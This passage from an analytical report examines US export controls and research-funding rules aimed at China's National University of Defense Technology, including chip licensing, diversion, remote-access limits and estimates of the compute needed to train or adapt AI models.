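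In September 2025, the House of Representatives' Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) reported that about 1,400 papers from Pentagon-backed research, published between June 2023 and June 2025, involved Chinese organisations. More than 700 involved organisations linked to China's defence research and industry, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI*. These figures show that such collaboration was still common more than eight years after NUDT's listing. But they do not give a separate count for NUDT, and a single two-year total cannot show whether collaboration rose or fell.

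The clearest evidence of ties ending comes from a condition on research funding. In 2026 the Department of War ordered 30 American institutions to audit their links with organisations on its section 1286 list, and with rebranded Confucius Institutes (Chinese government-backed language and culture centres), by 31 August or lose eligibility for federal research money. In October the department announced that the audits had ended more than 80 collaborations, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026). It is unclear how many of these, if any, involved NUDT. The endings cannot be attributed to the export listing, because the universities were responding to the threat to their funding.

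To isolate the effect of the listing, researchers would need to compare yearly counts of NUDT's foreign co-authored papers with those of similar universities that were not yet listed. They could use the Harbin Institute of Technology, which does a lot of defence research. BIS did not list it until June 2020, according to the University of Georgia's *Foreign Universities Listed as Parties of Concern by the Commerce Department*. If NUDT's joint papers had fallen behind Harbin's between 2015 and 2019, that would suggest the listing reduced collaboration, though papers often appear years after the work begins.

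A fall in collaboration after early 2020 would be much harder to explain. The pandemic stopped most travel, the visa proclamation came in May, and BIS listed several more Chinese universities in June. Chinese authorities can also limit where military scientists travel and what they publish. Because the Entity List doesn't restrict publishable research, much of its effect would probably come from universities being cautious, which is hard to distinguish from their reaction to these other factors.

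### The argument over tighter limits

Supporters of tighter limits argue that US taxpayers should not pay for research that helps China's armed forces. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said it had "zero tolerance for academic partnerships that compromise our national security", according to the Department of War. The export rules leave a gap, because a joint project can teach a NUDT scientist how to choose a method or fix a failed experiment, and that knowledge often needs no licence if it comes from publishable research. A funding ban discourages the whole relationship, so nobody has to judge each exchange.

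Opponents say broad bans also stop valuable civilian work. When the House passed the SAFE Research Act, BioCentury's *House passes bill that would end most U.S.-China academic research collaborations* (2025) cited a collaboration the act would have barred, in which the US National Cancer Institute and Chinese universities analysed 8,575 tumours to find new targets for cancer treatment. The American Association of Veterinary Medical Colleges (2025) warned of a "chilling effect" on researchers' willingness to work with Chinese partners or graduate students.

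This objection is much weaker for NUDT than for most Chinese universities. NUDT is part of the armed forces, and a cancer study with a civilian university is little evidence of the value of working with it. But the funding rules apply to whole lists of institutions. The Pentagon's July 2026 additions included Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which are large and do extensive civilian research. The NSF ban would cover nearly all Chinese research institutions, according to a news report that the Society of Environmental Journalists reposted as *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*.

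Lawful work can also suffer when universities check more than the export rules require. The University of Georgia requires its export control office to vet every research collaboration with a listed institution, as well as visitors and exchanges of information. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Considerations for Entities on BIS Entity List* lists guest lectures among the activities to review. These checks can catch problems such as controlled code in a shared folder, but they also give scientists with legal projects a reason to choose another partner.

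## Can export controls keep computing power from military AI?

Export controls can make it hard for an organisation such as NUDT to assemble the tens of thousands of chips it might need to train a leading AI model. They are much less likely to stop it getting the few chips it needs to adapt or run an existing model. The United States now restricts access to computing power ("compute") by naming particular buyers on the Entity List, requiring licences for powerful chips going to anyone in China and, since November 2026, restricting the large-scale rental of such chips in foreign data centres.

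### Naming the buyer

The Entity List lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restrict sales to organisations it distrusts without restricting other trade. For that to work, sellers have to recognise the buyer, and the goods have to stay with the buyer. Military-civil fusion weakens this approach, as BIS has argued. In 2022 the bureau made the point about its controls on Americans who help foreign weapons programmes. Those controls generally applied only if the Americans knew what their work was for. BIS (2023) extended the point to ordinary trade in its response to public comments on the 2022 rule, writing that military-civil fusion had made it "much more challenging" to identify sales that would serve only civilian purposes.

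A Chinese cloud company could buy chips for its commercial customers and train a model for the navy a year later. The exporter would then have supplied a military project even if it had checked every name correctly. This is a good reason to look beyond a list of names. But BIS gave no estimate of how often civilian hardware ends up in military use, and without one the argument could justify restricting almost anything sold to China. BIS answered that it restricts only key technologies and tries not to impair civilian trade.

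A listed organisation can also buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list. BIS's 50% ownership rule of September 2025, known as the affiliates rule, was meant to close this gap. It added listed parties' holdings together, so it would have covered a chip designer owned 30% by NUDT and 20% by Phytium. It would not have exposed CSCC, the name under which NUDT bought from Cadence, because CSCC was an alias, not a subsidiary.

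The affiliates rule had been in force for about six weeks when BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) halted it. The latest extension of the suspension runs to 10 January 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links it to the trade truce between the two countries. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China continued its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations for the same two months. Whether the rule returns in January may therefore depend more on trade talks than on how often listed organisations use subsidiaries.

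### Restricting the chip

If a chip needs a licence for every customer in China, the seller doesn't have to work out which customers are military. BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the requirement also covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026).

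The case-by-case policy of January 2026 applies to the H200 and other chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security rule, the exporter must certify that shipments of a chip to China will not exceed half of those to American customers or delay American orders. An independent US laboratory must test samples before export. The chips also pass through the United States so that the government can collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

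Military and listed users get no such relaxation. The exporter must certify that the sale does not breach the separate controls on these users. The Chinese buyer must screen its own remote customers to keep out organisations such as NUDT, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Once the chips arrive, BIS depends largely on the buyer to do this screening, so it is again difficult to identify the real user.

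*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the first licensed H200s went to ByteDance and Tencent. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That would have been enough to buy about 39,000 H200s at $61,500 each, the price Northwestern Polytechnical University paid a reseller. In November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments, without explaining why. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed staff to approve the sales faster.

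The main weakness of controlling chips by type is diversion. Northwestern Polytechnical's contracts to rent H200 servers date from January, seven months before the first reported licensed deliveries, so those chips were probably either in China illegally or in a data centre abroad. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be very roughly a million chips if each accounts for 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

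Members of Congress from both parties have responded by calling for chip tracking and closer oversight of exports, Baptista reported. Senator Tom Cotton's proposed Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location and would require exporters to report diversions to BIS. A chip could verify its location by exchanging signed messages with a server in a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second would prove that the chip was no more than 150 kilometres from the server.

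Tracking would help most with chips that smugglers move to China from countries such as Malaysia. It would do little about a chip that a licensed Chinese buyer resells or rents to a military laboratory in the same city, since a chip's location does not show who is using it. Chips already sold without the feature might also go untracked. An owner could take a chip offline, although losing contact with it would give BIS a reason to investigate.

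The controls also may not cover the right chips. One commenter, whom BIS did not name, cited research showing that China's military systems mainly use older chips made in China, which US controls barely affect. BIS conceded that some weapons may not need the most advanced chips, but said advanced chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for supercomputers used in weapons design. BIS's argument supports restricting chips for a Tianhe supercomputer more strongly than restricting chips for drones.

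### Restricting remote use

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could usually rent one abroad. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing cloud computing capacity was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In 2023 BIS acknowledged that rentals could undermine its chip controls. The House of Representatives later voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which was meant to close this gap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

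The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows they are for a data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of compute to an organisation headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the organisation's ultimate parent is based there. BIS reviews applications case by case. The rule still does not treat computing time itself as an export.

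"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 760 H200s. A supplier needs a licence to send 1,000 H200s to a data centre in Japan if it knows that the operator will rent them all to a Chinese AI company. If the operator finds the Chinese customer only after the chips arrive, the operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already providing this much compute to such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If they don't, they risk future export restrictions.

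The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. To qualify, the customer must use the compute only for that purpose, and the exemption carries reporting duties, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The data centre would have to be confident that the customer was not also training other models on the same chips.

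BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

A Chinese customer might try to stay under the threshold by renting smaller amounts of computing power from several data centres. The rule partly addresses this by adding together "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as those networked to work as a unified whole. Unconnected data centres would count separately. They are poorly suited to training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but they would suit many small projects. The eight-chip servers that Northwestern Polytechnical rented each have only about 1% of the threshold amount.

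The rule also gives Chinese companies a reason to train models at home on chips already in the country and use foreign data centres mainly to run the models. SemiAnalysis thinks this may happen. The rule has still had a large commercial effect. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

### What two chips can do

Northwestern Polytechnical bought two H200s in October 2026. An H200 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of about 15,800, comfortably below the 21,000 ceiling in the January policy. Chips rarely reach their rated speed in practice, so assume that these two average 40% of it for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds:

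2 × (990 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2 × 10²¹ operations

A very large training run might take 10²⁶ operations, roughly 50,000 times as many. Even if each chip ran at the maximum speed the January ceiling allows, the training run would still be about 37,000 times larger.

| H200s, at 40% of rated speed | Operations in 30 days | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the October purchase) | 2 × 10²¹ | About 4,000 years |
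| 8 (one rented server) | 8 × 10²¹ | About 1,000 years |
| 760 (about the remote-access threshold) | 8 × 10²³ | More than 10 years |
| 32,500 | 3 × 10²⁵ | About 3 months |

Better training methods could reduce the total, but a run a tenth of the size would still take the two chips about 400 years.

Adapting an existing model takes far less computing power. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, the two chips could train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 5 billion tokens in a month. A specialised collection, such as a laboratory's technical reports, would usually be much smaller.

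Memory is a tighter limit. The two H200s have 282 gigabytes of memory in total. The model takes up about 140, but retraining all its parameters would require more memory than the two chips have. The laboratory could instead use a standard technique that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of new ones. A model with a trillion parameters would not fit on two H200s even at 8 bits per parameter, but it would fit on a server with eight.

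Renting chips makes this cheap. Baptista found a Chinese procurement notice that listed access to the H800, a chip of the same generation, at 10 yuan per chip-hour. At that rate, renting two H800s for a month would cost 14,400 yuan, or about $2,000.

A military laboratory could therefore download a published model, adapt it to summarise intelligence reports and run it for a small team without approaching the remote-access threshold. This does not show that NUDT or Northwestern Polytechnical has done so. Controls could still limit how widely an army uses such a model, because serving thousands of people at once takes many more chips.

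### The argument over selling to China

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wants tighter limits. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he welcomed the remote-access rule and said that America's most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". This is truer of Nvidia's newest chips than of the H200. Other lawmakers argue that Nvidia's best chips could speed up China's work on weapons design and intelligence analysis. The two-chip example only partly supports their argument, because a small project could go ahead even under very strict limits. Their argument is stronger for large weapons simulations and for training new models, which need many chips in one place.

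Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, argued that selling to China preserves American technological leadership and keeps Chinese customers reliant on US technology. In April he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. Nvidia had an obvious financial interest in this view, but a Chinese developer whose software runs on Nvidia chips does have less reason to switch to a domestic supplier. However, this reliance gives Washington leverage only if Chinese customers are free to keep buying, and Beijing has been restricting their purchases too.

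The Chinese government rejects the controls. Its commerce ministry said the United States had stretched the concept of national security, abused export controls and interfered in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies. It threatened countermeasures if Washington persists, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The remote-access rule restricts a lot of civilian business, since it covers Chinese companies with no known military ties. But in its statement, the ministry did not address the American claim that the armed forces benefit from civilian computing.

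### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics of the controls argue that cutting off American chips creates a protected market for Chinese ones. BIS accepted in 2023 that Chinese suppliers might try to fill the gap, but said it had aimed the controls at key items that China did not make itself.

Since then Nvidia has lost much of its Chinese market. Huang said in October 2025 that its share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. By August 2026 Chinese chips dominated the market, and the H200 had arrived too late to change that, according to James. Both US controls and China's own restrictions contributed to Nvidia's decline. Beijing was approving H200 imports case by case, and Chinese buyers had to keep most of their US-licensed allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips per company, outside the mainland. Beijing's caution may itself be a response to the controls,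 since Washington had shown that it could cut off supply.

Market share is also a poor measure of progress in chipmaking. When Nvidia leaves the market, Chinese companies' share rises even if they don't make more chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Introl, which sells data-centre services, argues that the controls have widened the gap in AI computing power between the US and China.

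Chinese buyers' choices suggest that domestic chips are not yet a full substitute. In September 2026 Shenzhen University paid 769,800 yuan (about $108,000) for three Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States bans from export to China, according to Baptista. The controls have probably brought Chinese chip designers more customers and government support. It is less clear that they have raised output, because the United States also restricts the machines that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips.
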